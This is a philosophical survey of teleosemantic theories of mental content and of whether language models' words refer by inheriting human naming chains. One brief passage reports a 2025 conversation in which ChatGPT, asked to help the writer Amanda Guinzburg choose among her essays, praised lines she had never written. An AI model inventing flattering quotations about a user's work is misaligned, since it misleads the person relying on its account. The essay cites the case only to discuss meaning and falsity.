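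To find the rule, Millikan looks at past occasions when the consumers' behaviour helped to preserve consumers of that kind, and asks which correspondence between signals and the world explains that success. She calls this a Normal explanation, with a capital N because the successful occasions may have been rare. Bees that followed a dance by flying 400 metres towards the sun found food because there was nectar there, so the dance means that there is nectar 400 metres towards the sun.

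Flying also depended on oxygen and gravity, but the dance doesn't mean *there is enough oxygen*. Millikan could reply that only conditions specific to the signal count, and there was just as much oxygen when no bee was dancing. Conditions that did vary are harder to exclude. A meal does a frog no good if the fly carries a disease or a crow is standing nearby, so the frog's signal might seem to mean *uninfected food with no crow about*. Millikan replies that the frog's visual system can't have the function of producing a signal with such a precise meaning, since nothing that reaches the frog's eyes carries that information. This reply depends on what the producer can detect, which counts against the common description of her theory as purely consumer-based.

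### What the frog's state represents

A frog snaps at flies, and also at a dark pellet that an experimenter moves past it. In the simplified account philosophers usually give, each cell in an array behind the frog's eye responds to a small dark shape in one part of the scene. When a cell fires strongly enough, the frog's tongue shoots out to that place. What does the firing represent?

On Millikan's theory, the signal's consumer is the mechanism that turns the frog and fires its tongue. Its function is to provide food, and it succeeded in the past when the signal corresponded to food. So the signal means *frog food here*, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it as food.

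Papineau agrees about the error but not quite about the content. Catching an insect leads to swallowing it, digesting it, and eventually having offspring. From this chain of effects, he picks out the prey-catching system's specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have as a component of the frog. A heart's specific function is to pump blood, not to supply the body with oxygen, because the heart may still be doing its job if the lungs fail. Similarly, if the frog catches an insect but its stomach doesn't work, the prey-catching system hasn't failed. The system's specific function is to catch flying insects, so the signal means *flying insect here*.

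Neander reached a very different answer by starting with the system that produces the state. On her theory, a sensory state represents whatever the sensory system has the function of producing that state in response to. The frog's visual system responds to things that are small, dark and moving. It has never responded to how nutritious they are, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no ancestral frog possessed. The signal therefore means *something small, dark and moving here*. A healthy frog that snaps at a pellet has represented the pellet correctly, even though the pellet isn't food. A frog can still misrepresent, as when one with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, tries to catch its own limbs.

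The visual system also responds to the pattern of light on the frog's retina, so Neander needs to explain why the signal isn't about light. She argues that selection favoured responding to the light because that was a means of responding to the small dark thing, not the other way round.

Paul Pietroski invented a case that makes Neander's choice look natural. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These kimu enjoy the state, so they climb the nearest hill each dawn to see the sunrise. The climb takes them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valleys at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. On Millikan's theory, the state means that a place is free of snorf. But these kimu would eagerly walk towards a red flag planted among snorf, and some of them may never have seen a snorf. Pietroski thinks the kimu are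 obviously representing red.

Papineau replies that the story leads us to imagine more than it contains. If the kimu also used the state to find apples and avoid blood, the presence of red could well be the condition that made all these behaviours succeed. If the state only ever moves them away from danger, *snorf-free* is a fair reading. This reply is persuasive because it ties content to how many tasks a state serves, which a biologist could investigate, rather than to how we picture the kimu's experience.

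The dispute also reflects different explanatory aims. Neander wanted contents that fit the science of vision, in which a visual system registers surface features before anything else. Papineau thinks the point of ascribing content is to explain why actions succeed. A fisherman's belief that there are lobsters in the bay explains why he puts his traps there, and the truth of the belief explains why he catches some.

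### Functions that come from learning

By 1986 Dretske had added function to his correlational theory, so that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He tested the idea on ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which pull them towards magnetic north and so down into mud with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them will lead them up into water with more oxygen, which kills them. The bacteria's magnets have misrepresented where the oxygen is if their function is to indicate low-oxygen conditions, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske saw no way to choose between these two descriptions of their function.

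His solution was to require learning. An animal that can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing has no fixed list of signals that its state could be about instead. In his 1988 book he described how conditioning can give an inner state the function of indicating something. As Stich summarises it, an inner state C indicates some condition F, and training links C to a movement M. C then causes M because C indicates F, and indicating F has become C's function. For example, a rat might have a state that indicates a certain tone, and learn to press a bar when it hears the tone because pressing it brings food.

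This gives a precise role to an individual's history, but requiring learning for all determinate content seems too strict, because it would deny such content to the perceptions an animal is born with. Dretske later appears to have dropped the requirement. His definition of indication is also a problem, since R indicates F only if the probability of F is 1, given R and suitable background conditions. A jumpy vervet's eagle call falls far short of that. Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argued that Dretske's combination of correlation and function fails to produce representation, although parts of the failure point towards a better theory.

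### Shea's task functions

Shea's theory keeps both ingredients but changes each of them. In place of biological functions in general he uses task functions. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions. The system must produce it robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances. And something must explain why the system tends to produce it, such as natural selection, learning from feedback, or the outcome's having helped the system itself to survive. (Deliberate design also counts, but it can't explain original content because designers have contentful intentions.)

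Shea illustrates this with a simple machine that moves along a line and recharges at a power source. Say the source is at position 10. The machine has a register *r* that tracks its position, a stored value *t* = 10, and a circuit that computes

δ = *t* − *r*.

δ drives the wheels. At position 4, δ is 6 and the machine goes forward. If someone pushes it to 13, δ becomes −3 and it backs up. It stops when δ is 0. Reaching the power source is a robust outcome, and the machine is still running only because it has reached the source before, so reaching the source is one of its task functions. Now suppose a fault makes *r* read 3 too high. The machine stops at 7 and its battery runs down, because *r* misrepresented its position and so it failed to reach the source.

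The register represents position because the correlation between *r* and position directly explains how the machine gets to the power source. In other systems, a structural resemblance explains success. Cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the rat is in particular places, and cells for neighbouring places tend to activate one another. The pattern of connections mirrors the distances between places, and the rat uses it to plan short routes. The resemblance matters to content because the rat uses it to perform one of its functions. Resemblance alone wouldn't give the cells content, since almost anything resembles something else in structure. Shea accepts more than one such relation as a basis for content, which makes him a pluralist.

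In a later reply to critics, Shea explains why these features tend to occur together. Processes such as selection and learning favour robust outcomes, and a good way to produce an outcome robustly is to use internal states that are reliably related to the world. His theory doesn't require a separate consumer. This makes it easier to apply to brains, where signals run forwards, backwards and sideways, and it is often hard to identify a part that only receives them.

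The frog's task function is to catch a fly at a particular place, and the signal's correlation with flies explains how the frog does this. The signal correlates more closely with small dark things, but that correlation explains the catch less directly. Shea thinks nothing settles whether the content is *fly* or *flying nutritious object*, and he uses "flyish" to cover both.

| Theory | What the frog's signal represents | Is snapping at a pellet an error? |
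|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Frog food | Yes |
| Papineau | A flying insect | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Shea | A fly or a flying nutritious object | Yes |

### Indeterminate functions

Fodor used the frog to argue that functions can't fix content at all. Suppose that, where frogs live, every fly is a small, dark, moving thing and every small, dark, moving thing is a fly. Then a mechanism for catching flies is also a mechanism for catching small, dark, moving things, and evolution provides no reason to prefer either description.

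Shea answers that selection is a causal process, and properties that always occur together can still have different effects. Frogs that caught flies did well because flies are nutritious, not because flies are small and dark. This seems right, and it refutes the argument as Fodor stated it.

A harder problem remains, because selection can favour a trait for a whole chain of effects. Neander described antelopes with an altered form of haemoglobin that let them take up more oxygen. They could therefore climb higher and reach better summer pasture, which made them healthier. All of these effects helped the trait spread. The frog's signal likewise exists because of a chain that runs from a dark shape to a catch and then to a meal.

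Specific functions help with the later links in the chain, but they don't settle the dispute about the frog. Papineau took the idea from Neander, who had used it to argue that the signal represents a small dark thing. Papineau thinks she was wrong to assume that a healthy animal's mechanism can't fail merely because its surroundings are unhelpful. On her assumption, a sound visual system that fires at a speck of mud has done its job and the signal is not an error, whereas on Papineau's view the system has failed. The facts about frogs don't seem to decide between these views.

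Some indeterminacy may be acceptable anyway. A frog has no other states that would distinguish flies from flying food, so it would be odd if its signal represented exactly one of the two. In more complex systems, the parts constrain what each other can represent, because the content of one part's states has to make sense of how the next part uses them. This suggests that people's mental states could have determinate content, but that hasn't yet been shown.

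### Swampman

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, a molecule-for-molecule replica of himself. Swampman walks out, greets Davidson's friends and appears to discuss philosophy. He has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. His organs therefore have no functions on the selected-effect theory, and standard teleosemantics implies that he has no beliefs and sees nothing as red or round. His friends would find this incredible. It is even more incredible if he is conscious, since it is hard to imagine experiencing red without something seeming red.

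Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman, a chance duplicate of a person with no history of selection, has no functions and so represents nothing. A good theory can overturn an intuitive classification, as happened when people stopped counting whales as fish. In nature, nothing as intricate as an eye arises without selection, so we habitually attribute functions to anything that intricate. On their view, this habit explains why Swampman seems to have functions too.

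Papineau now prefers a different defence. Teleosemantics, he says, is a discovery about what representation consists in in the actual world, as chemistry discovered what water consists in. An imaginary being with beliefs but no history is no more of a threat to it than imaginary water made of XYZ is to chemistry. He concedes that if Swampman really turned up, teleosemantics would be false. That is a large concession, and it leaves the theory depending on an accident's never happening. (A copy of a trained model is a different case, because it isn't an accident and has an ancestor.)

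Other theorists define function without appealing to history. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has a function if performing it would contribute to the organism's fitness, which could be true of Swampman from the moment he exists. Critics have attacked this account heavily.

Shea keeps the history but needs much less of it. He imagines two swamp monkeys, one that reaches for grapes and one that always reaches 15 degrees to the right of them. When they first appear, nothing makes one reach a success and the other a failure, since each monkey is doing what it is disposed to do. After a while, grasping grapes has fed the first monkey and reinforced its way of reaching, so the monkey has a task function and its states begin to have content. Shea still has to deny content to a newly created Swampman, but only briefly. This makes his the easiest of the historical replies to accept, because a creature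 that begins without a history can soon come to have thoughts.

### Concepts too new for evolution

Natural selection might explain an animal's representations of food and predators, but no gene has spread because it made people think about carburettors. Quarks are a further difficulty because they are everywhere, so no ancestor could have gained an advantage by distinguishing their presence from their absence.

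New things can inherit functions from the mechanisms that make them. A chameleon's skin may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has ever been, but the colour still has the function of matching the branch the chameleon is sitting on, because the mechanism that produces it has the function of matching the skin to whatever is under the animal. Millikan calls this a derived function. Papineau applies the idea to sentences and thoughts, using the example that old tables make good toothpicks. Probably nobody had thought this before he wrote it, but the thought gets its function from a system that builds complex thoughts out of simpler concepts.

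The simpler concepts need functions too. Papineau suggests that the concept "table" might get its function from learning, which keeps some mental responses and discards others. Functions can also come from non-genetic inheritance, in which children pick up ways of thinking from their parents, and those ways can spread because they help the people who have them.

Shea doubts that derived functions can account for enough cases. A baby's face-tracking mechanism plausibly evolved to recognise individuals, so when it learns his father's face, the new state has the function of tracking his father. But much human learning relies on mechanisms that detect patterns of any kind. If someone learns to recognise the song of a loon, a diving bird, the new state might be supposed to track loons, this particular loon, or a pattern of sound. The mechanism's function doesn't settle which, because its only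 function is to find patterns. What the listener goes on to do with the state, and which results reinforce it, could settle the matter, and this is why Shea relies on learning with feedback. No one has yet given an account of this kind for *quark* or *democracy*, but rival theories of content haven't explained those concepts either.

### A target without a content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin agree that evolution has given animals states that track things and guide behaviour towards them. In their view, this gives a state a target, much as a thrown ball can have one, but doesn't make it represent the target as being any particular way. According to Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, Hutto and Myin's argument requires a state with content to be capable of being true or false and to be able to present the same thing in different ways, as the names "Hesperus"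 and "Phosphorus" do.

Hutto and Myin say that adding a function to a correlation doesn't produce truth or falsity. Mann and Pain reply that Millikan never built content from correlation, which is a statistical relation between types of event and takes many cases to measure. She starts from correspondence, which holds or fails to hold between one signal and one state of affairs. The function of the watching bees determines which place a particular dance is supposed to correspond to, and if there is no nectar there, the dance is false. The reply works well for Millikan, but Mann and Pain allow that the objection may apply to Dretske and Neander, who do start from correlation.

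Teleosemanticists such as Millikan reject the demand for different ways of presenting the same thing. Millikan explains in other terms how someone can fail to realise that Hesperus is Phosphorus. If her explanation fails, teleosemantics will have to supply something more, at least for human thought. It is much less clear that the theory needs this addition to account for a bee's dance.

Tyler Burge objects that teleosemantics implies that too many things have representations, including plants and bacteria, whose behavior biology can explain just as well without mentioning content. Some defenders accept that bacteria represent. Peter Schulte instead proposes that sensory representation requires a constancy mechanism, such as the one that lets us see a person walking away as staying the same size while their image on the retina shrinks. Shea's robustness requirement is weaker. A plant that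 closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't meet it, but a plant that also closes them when the light changes only just meets it.

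## Whether machine-written words inherit human reference

A honeybee's dance has content because of the dances that came before it. Several philosophers argue that a language model's words similarly inherit their reference from the words people wrote in its training texts. Their opponents hold that a system that has only processed text can't produce words that refer to anything.

### The argument from form

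In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller distinguished form from meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks, pixels, bytes or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. A model that learns from text alone receives only form. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, quotes their conclusion that such a system has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

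Bender and Koller illustrate this with a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. The octopus might learn to imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly. But it has never been on land and can't connect the word to the thing, so Bender and Koller say it doesn't know what "coconut" means. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, points out that Bender and Koller don't separate meaning from reference, so it is unclear what their argument implies about reference.

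A simpler argument is about reference alone:

1. A language model's only inputs are strings of symbols.
2. The way symbols are arranged doesn't determine what they refer to.
3. So the model's words don't refer to anything.

Mandelkern and Linzen set out this argument and reject it, though many people find it tempting because a text-trained model has never tasted an apple and can't sort apples from oranges. They note that it concerns what a model's words refer to, whereas Bender and Koller ask what a model can learn. A word can refer to something its user hasn't learned to identify, as Putnam's use of "elm" shows. So even if Bender and Koller's octopus never learns what a coconut is, "coconut" in its messages may still refer to coconuts.

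There are also doubts about the claim concerning learning. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that a statistical analysis can uncover properties that nobody marked in the data. In a well-known result from 2013, researchers derived vectors for words from plain text and found that, roughly,

v(woman) − v(man) = v(queen) − v(king).

The vectors had encoded something like the difference between feminine and masculine, though the text contained no labels for it. Grindrod acknowledges that a sceptic can accept this result and still deny that a model has any access to the relation between "queen" and actual queens.

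### From Luke to the model

Mandelkern and Linzen's reply begins with Luke, the logic student who sent a false text message about Peano. They add that he had never heard of Peano until he read a very short article. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The article consisted of one false sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and this is all the information Luke has about Peano.
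2. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano, so his word "Peano" refers to Peano.
3. Luke has no experience of Peano, no true belief of any substance about him, and no ability to tell him from Gödel. None of these can be what makes his word refer.
4. What makes it refer is the word's history, since Luke's use of "Peano" goes back through other people's uses to Peano himself.
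5. The words in a model's training text have histories of the same kind.
6. So if a model's use of "Peano" continues that history in the right way, it refers to Peano too, whether or not the model has any access to the history.

Mandelkern and Linzen agree that the arrangement of symbols doesn't determine reference. But they argue that a model's inputs are more than arrangements of symbols, because people had already used those words to refer to things.

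Luke could refer to Peano without having any useful true beliefs about him. Even his belief that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano" could be false. It would be false if their contemporaries had called both Peano and Gödel "Georg Kreisel" and the names we use had come later.

The conclusion is conditional and concerns only the model's words, not the model as a speaker. Mandelkern and Linzen say they have no decisive evidence that the condition is met.

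The contrast between Luke and the ants doesn't show that history is enough, because the ants lack both the history behind Luke's word and his intention to tell his friend something. A parrot taught to say "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" makes sounds with a causal history leading back to Peano, but Grindrod still classes it with the ants, as failing to use the sentence meaningfully. Anyone who thinks language models are different has to explain what "in the right way" means in the conclusion, and why a model meets that condition if a parrot doesn't.

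### Passing a name to a machine

Koch's explanation divides Kripke's theory into reference-fixing, in which someone first names a thing, and reference-transmission, in which other people pick the name up. A text-trained model can't name a thing by pointing to it. It might introduce a name by description, but this matters little because nearly all the names in its output are already in use. The main question is whether the model can join the chain through which people pass those names on.

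A chatbot could join a chain of reference through conversation. If a user tells it about her dog Biscuit, its later uses of "Biscuit" could take their reference from hers. Koch notes that most chatbots don't add users' messages to their training data, so this reference would last only as long as the chat. Training is the more important way to join, because the people who wrote the training texts were already links in chains leading back to Obama, Peano and everyone else they wrote about.

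Repeating a name isn't enough to inherit its reference. In Kripke's example, someone who names a pet aardvark "Napoleon" doesn't use the name to refer to the emperor. Koch concludes that something must ensure continuity between other people's uses of a name and the newcomer's. In people, an intention to use the name as others do can ensure this. Koch assumes that models have no intentions and argues that their design ensures continuity instead, since engineers build them to use words as the training texts do. Whether anything can replace the intention is disputed. Koch's argument also wouldn't cover a system trained to depart from human usage.

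This improves on Mandelkern and Linzen's argument because it identifies a mechanism that connects the model to the chain. Before anyone knew the composition of water, texts on Earth and Twin Earth could have been identical letter for letter, and two models trained on them could have exactly the same parameters. On this account, "water" would still refer to H₂O in the Earth model's output and to XYZ in the Twin Earth model's. Externalists already accept the same conclusion about the woman on Earth and her duplicate, though it may sound absurd.

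Koch also argues that his conclusion doesn't depend on Kripke's version of the causal theory. On Evans's version, a name refers to the dominant source of the information associated with it. Evans had beliefs and similar mental states in mind, but a notebook can also store information. Koch proposes that, for a model, the relevant information is the statistical data about which words surround the name. The name then refers to the dominant source of the information that the people who wrote the training texts associated with it. He adapts Devitt's theory in a similar way. Koch calls these adaptations rough sketches, and in both, reference still depends on the source of the human writers' information.

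Koch then extends the argument beyond names to what the philosopher Christian Nimtz calls paradigm terms, which apply to whatever stands in a certain relation to actual samples, as "water" does. Terms for natural kinds are the standard examples, but Koch also includes social terms such as "money" and "point guard", a position in basketball. If people can pass on such terms as they pass on names, a model can pick them up in the same way.

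### Theories of language and theories of thought

Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion without relying on Kripke. He thinks philosophers have used the wrong theories to judge whether a language model's sentences mean anything. Theories of linguistic content address that question, but most philosophers have asked whether the model's internal states meet the conditions proposed for perceptions and beliefs to have content. Grindrod doubts that those states do, partly because he thinks fine-tuning makes too marginal a difference.

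The two kinds of theory could give different answers because a speaker can rely on an existing language, whereas perceiving a cat doesn't depend on anything similar. Grindrod, following the philosopher Emma Borg, points out that even if linguistic conventions arose from people's intentions, as Grice thought, this wouldn't show that people must have such intentions every time they follow a convention.

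He tests his proposal on two theories. In the first, from Evans's later book *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Evans describes a name as belonging to a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Some members, the producers, can recognise the thing and deal with it directly, so they can add to the information. Others, the consumers, use the name by drawing on what producers have supplied. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and our uses of it still refer to him.

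Grindrod argues that language models are consumers too. As evidence that they have stored the right kind of information, he cites their detailed answers to questions and two studies of early models, including BERT and GPT-2. Without special training, these models did fairly well at sorting names by type, for example labelling "Barbara" a person, "UK" a place and "NHS" an organisation. The studies are weak evidence of reference, because a model can label "Barbara" a person even if its use of the name doesn't trace back to any particular Barbara. The detailed answers are better evidence, because they contain information that people gathered about a particular individual.

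On this account, the sceptic is partly right. If every user of a name were a consumer, there would be no naming practice, so models depend on people who deal with the world directly. Systems that handle only text fit the description of a consumer, but a system that can recognise someone in a new photograph and report what she is doing comes closer to being a producer. Grindrod also departs from Evans, who required speakers to intend to take part in a particular naming practice.

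His second test is Millikan's theory of public language, which is separate from her theory of mental representation. A word, like a bee's dance, belongs to a lineage of copies. People keep reproducing it because its effects serve both speakers and hearers, and Millikan calls these effects its stabilising function. The indicative mood, for example, survives because it often gives hearers true beliefs. A particular sentence gets this function from its lineage, so it can have the function even if it deceives its hearer or nobody hears it. No particular mental state has to accompany it.

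On Grindrod's reading, a word is meaningful on a given occasion if its stabilising function helps explain why it appeared then. If an ant happens to leave a trail spelling "Nero" on a beach, the word's function doesn't help explain the trail. A language model has learned from an enormous record of words serving their functions, and the factors that led people to use a word affect when the model produces it. By contrast, he thinks a bigram model, which chooses each word based only on the one before it, is too shallow to capture why people use the words they do.

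That contrast is less secure than Grindrod suggests. A bigram model's counts also exist because people found those words useful, so the words' functions help explain its output, though only slightly. His condition seems to come in degrees, and he doesn't say how much of the explanation the function has to supply. He acknowledges that the function explains a model's choice of words differently from a person's, and he concludes that models come to use words meaningfully in a non-human way.

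### Why water and not oxygen

Ostertag's *Language Models and Externalism* argues mainly against the claim that a word's history makes it refer, which he calls naive externalism. Mandelkern and Linzen don't explicitly endorse this claim, but Ostertag contends that their quick argument for machine reference depends on it.

Ostertag starts from the idea that a question of the form "Why P?" is short for "Why P rather than Q?" According to Peter Lipton, an answer must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q. For example, only people with untreated syphilis develop paresis, and only about one in ten of them do. John has paresis, while José and Maryan, who never had syphilis, don't. John's untreated syphilis explains why he has paresis and they don't. But it only partly explains why John has paresis, since most people with untreated syphilis never develop it.

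Ostertag thinks a word's history explains its reference in the same partial way. It explains why "water" on Earth refers to H₂O rather than XYZ, because people on Earth have been dealing with H₂O and XYZ has had no part in the word's history. But it doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because every encounter with H₂O has also been an encounter with oxygen. The word traces back to both, and any baptism took place in the presence of both.

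Deferring to chemists doesn't obviously help, because they also apply "water" to samples that are far from pure H₂O, as when a thirsty chemist asks for a glass of water. If only their scientific uses count, we need to explain why ordinary speakers defer to exactly those uses. Usage also varies within the laboratory. A chemist who needs a warm water bath will accept water with a normal mixture of isotopes, but one running an isotope-sensitive experiment may not.

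Ostertag considers the reply that "Why does 'water' refer to H₂O?" has no implied "rather than something else". He answers that the word's history would still be a poor explanation of its reference for anyone who knows that the same history also involves oxygen.

He is right that history isn't the whole explanation. But his oxygen example is a form of the qua problem, and nobody concludes from that problem that people's words don't refer. Something besides causal history must make "water" refer to water rather than oxygen, such as the namer's thought that this is a *liquid*.

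A defender of inheritance could respond by using Koch's division between fixing reference and transmitting it. Whatever made "water" refer to water rather than oxygen did so when people established the word, and later users needn't settle this again. Luke does nothing to determine that "Peano" refers to the whole man and not to his head. A model might similarly inherit a reference that people have already made determinate. This response is weaker than naive externalism, because it assumes that people's words refer and explains only how a model's words could share their reference.

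Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if the model had referential intentions, or if reference didn't require deferring to other people's usage, but he doubts that either condition holds. He also reads Kripke as holding that referential intentions are part of what links one use of a name to the next, so a purely causal chain is not enough.

### Words that are not like names

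The sentence about Peano contains words besides the name. If "proved" or "incomplete" had no content in a model's output, the sentence couldn't be false, whoever "Peano" referred to. In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy accuse Mandelkern and Linzen of generalising from names and natural kind terms, which make up only a small part of a language.

Baggio and Murphy accept that every word has a history of use, but they doubt that all these histories lead back to things. "Democracy", "love" and "mathematics" seem to lead back to concepts, which people use to organise what they know and do. What other words refer to, such as "here", "us" and "them", depends on the speaker's situation, and it is unclear which place or people they would refer to when a model produces them.

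Koch's account of paradigm terms can answer part of this objection. People could have introduced "democracy" by pointing to Athens and applying the word to any government of the same type, provided that the type is objective enough for the word to pick out. This is harder to believe of "love". But a word's use might pass from people to models even if it didn't begin with a sample. Whatever gives "proved" its content in human speech, a model could inherit that content by continuing the same practice, and Millikan's lineages cover verbs as well as names. The objection therefore weakens a causal theory of how words first get their content more than it weakens the idea that models inherit it.

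Words such as "here" and "that" are a more serious difficulty, as Grindrod concedes, because people can't settle in advance what these words will refer to. Theories that try to explain reference without the speaker's intentions usually appeal to pointing, tone of voice or what is visibly prominent, and a model working with text has little access to any of these. Some cases are still straightforward, because "that" often refers back to something already mentioned in the conversation.

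Baggio and Murphy's deeper objection is to externalism itself. They hold that language works by activating concepts in individual minds, and that people communicate because their individual languages overlap. As Peter Strawson argued in 1950, people, not words, refer to things. Luke's message and the ants' trail give a reader exactly the same data, and we treat them differently only because we suspect that someone meant something by the message. On this view, Mandelkern and Linzen's question rests on a mistake, because even Luke's words don't refer.

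Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell English sentences. They think its output would obviously have no philosophical significance, even if it were as fluent and accurate as that of a model trained on Wikipedia. A causal-historical theorist can agree that the ant-trail model's words wouldn't refer, because the trails have no history of use, but denies that the same is true of the model trained on Wikipedia.

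Despite their scepticism, Baggio and Murphy want to be able to call a model's statements false. They worry that if "Peano taught in Bologna" were meaningless until someone interpreted it, responsibility for its truth would shift to its readers. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, make a similar point with a real conversation from 2025. The writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays, and it praised lines she had never written. Calling those quotations fabricated means taking the output to make claims about her essays.

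This is a good reason to want machine-written words to refer, but it doesn't prove that they do. A sceptic can say that readers gave the output its ordinary English meaning and found it false on that interpretation. Stone and Stojnić find such paraphrases cumbersome and worry that this approach would make all meaning, including that of human speech, a matter of interpretation.

Baggio and Murphy's own solution is that a model can't refer, but its sentences are *about* whatever they would be about if a person had produced them. This helps less than it seems to. "Peano taught in Bologna" is false because Peano himself didn't teach there. If being about Peano is enough to make the sentence false for that reason, then aboutness does what Mandelkern and Linzen wanted reference to do.

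### Which history a word has

Even a name with an unbroken causal history can share its spelling with another name. One history of "Paris" leads to a city in France and another to a city in Texas, and the spelling alone doesn't determine which history a model is continuing.

Mandelkern and Linzen suggest three ways to tell whether "kiwi" means the fruit or the bird when a model produces the sentence "Kim won't eat the kiwi". Researchers have found that BERT's vectors for an ambiguous word cluster by sense, so one could check which cluster the vector falls in. One could instead check whether the model gives a raised probability to the names of other birds. Failing that, the surrounding sentences will usually make the sense clear. These methods would help a reader identify a word's sense, but they don't explain what gives the word that sense.

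Stone and Stojnić try to explain what makes an utterance a use of one word rather than another. English has two words spelled "racket". The one for sports equipment goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, and the one for a noise began in Middle English as an imitation of the sound. According to psychologists who study speech, one entry in a speaker's mental dictionary becomes more active than the others and controls what the speaker says next. Stone and Stojnić argue that this entry determines which word the speaker has used, and that two people use the same word if their entries trace back to the same coining.

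They think something similar can happen in a language model. Early in training, the model's vectors for different occurrences of "racket" differ only by small random amounts. Training for better predictions then pushes the vectors for some occurrences towards sports words such as "tennis" and "serve", and away from the rest. The two words develop separate internal patterns, each with its own history. If this is right, evidence about a model's internal patterns bears on what its words refer to, because it can show which history a word continues.

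It also answers Baggio and Murphy's objection that models process tokens, not words. The tokeniser for GPT-4 splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and nobody ever passed on "lessness" as a word. But human listeners also have to find words in a continuous stream of sound, and "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want to rack it". Stone and Stojnić think what matters is whether the system then organises the pieces into words.

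Rhee accepts that words in a model's output can inherit a history, but thinks this doesn't explain how the model uses them appropriately. He argues that a name comes with a referential profile, a structured set of ways to describe its bearer, distinguish it from other things and correct mistakes about it. A question about capitals and a question about the Louvre require different parts of the profile of Paris. This may well describe what a competent model has to do. But both questions are about the same city, as Rhee would agree, so the difference between them doesn't affect what "Paris" refers to. Selecting a profile affects reference only when it decides between two names, such as those of Paris, France, and Paris, Texas.

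### Joining a speech community

In an early version of their paper, Mandelkern and Linzen said the key question was whether a model belongs to a linguistic community whose use of "Peano" goes back to Peano. In the published version, they ask instead whether the model's use of the name has the right kind of causal-historical chain behind it, but they still treat belonging to a speech community as the way to get such a chain. Their evidence that models belong to such a community is that models converse in apparently ordinary ways, which they admit is only a preliminary reason.

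Membership in a linguistic community may require drawing the inferences that other members draw. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech can still infer from "This is an elm" that it is a tree. This requirement is unlikely to exclude language models, because they learn relations among words better than anything else. A model might even belong to so many communities that some of its words have no determinate reference. "Football", for example, means one game in British texts and another in American ones, though people who have lived in both countries have the same problem on a smaller scale.

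Baggio and Murphy think that a model would be at best a very unusual member of a community of speakers, since it can't locate itself in physical or social space and has no intentions. They compare it to Codsworth, a robot in the *Fallout* video games that seems to belong to such a community but only rearranges recordings of a dead man's speech. They suggest that the characters a model plays might be better candidates for membership than the model, but conclude that these characters also lack the mental structures that reference needs.

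Membership in a speech community may not be necessary for reference. Mandelkern and Linzen mention a proposal by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald that models aren't members of ours, but their words refer anyway because models are causally sensitive to whether the text they learn from is intelligible.

Mandelkern and Linzen end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and turns his brainwaves into replies. He gradually learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would say that he has joined our speech community and is referring to Peano. If so, someone's words can refer even if text is their only contact with the world. But Izzy is a human who wants to get out, so his case can't show whether a system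 without wants or intentions could join the community.

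## Whether reference needs intentions a model may lack

In Kripke's account, someone who picks up a name must intend to keep its reference. Izzy can meet this condition, but a language model may not. Koch thinks a model's design can take the place of this intention. If nothing can, the words of a model that lacks the intention don't refer, however good their history.

### How much a speaker has to intend

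Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a demanding version of the intention requirement from a thin one. On the demanding version, a speaker's word refers to something if and only if she intends it to refer to whatever fits a cluster of her substantive beliefs about that thing. Luke is a counterexample because his only substantive belief about Peano is that Peano proved incompleteness. Since he wants to speak truly, the demanding version implies that he refers to Gödel when he says "Peano". But he refers to Peano, so the demanding intention is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference.

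On the thin version, the speaker only has to intend the word to refer to whatever its history in her community makes it refer to. This can't require her to think explicitly about reference or communities, since young children can use names without doing so. It could require something implicit, such as representing herself as part of a speech community and intending to follow its usage. Luke has such an implicit intention and the ants don't. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models do.

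Mandelkern and Linzen mention two reasons to think a model might have intentions. People readily say that a robotic arm intends to pick up a cup, and a model may learn to represent what writers are trying to communicate because this helps it predict their words. Neither is strong evidence. The remark about the robotic arm may be a figure of speech, and a journalist can predict a politician's next sentence by working out what the politician wants to convey, without intending to convey it himself. Someone might also object that intending requires consciousness or goals of one's own, and that models have neither. Mandelkern and Linzen reasonably warn against setting a standard for models that small children would fail.

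### Speakers and their words

A speaker can refer to one person while her words refer to another. Stone and Stojnić describe a doctor who wants Mary to have her medication at 6 pm and believes she is in Room 9. He looks at his watch, points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." But Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and the watch stopped an hour ago, at 4 pm. A nurse who gives Jane the medication at 7 pm can fairly claim to have followed his instructions. The doctor was referring to Mary, but his words referred to Jane. Similarly, a language model's words might refer to someone even if the model never refers to anyone as a speaker does.

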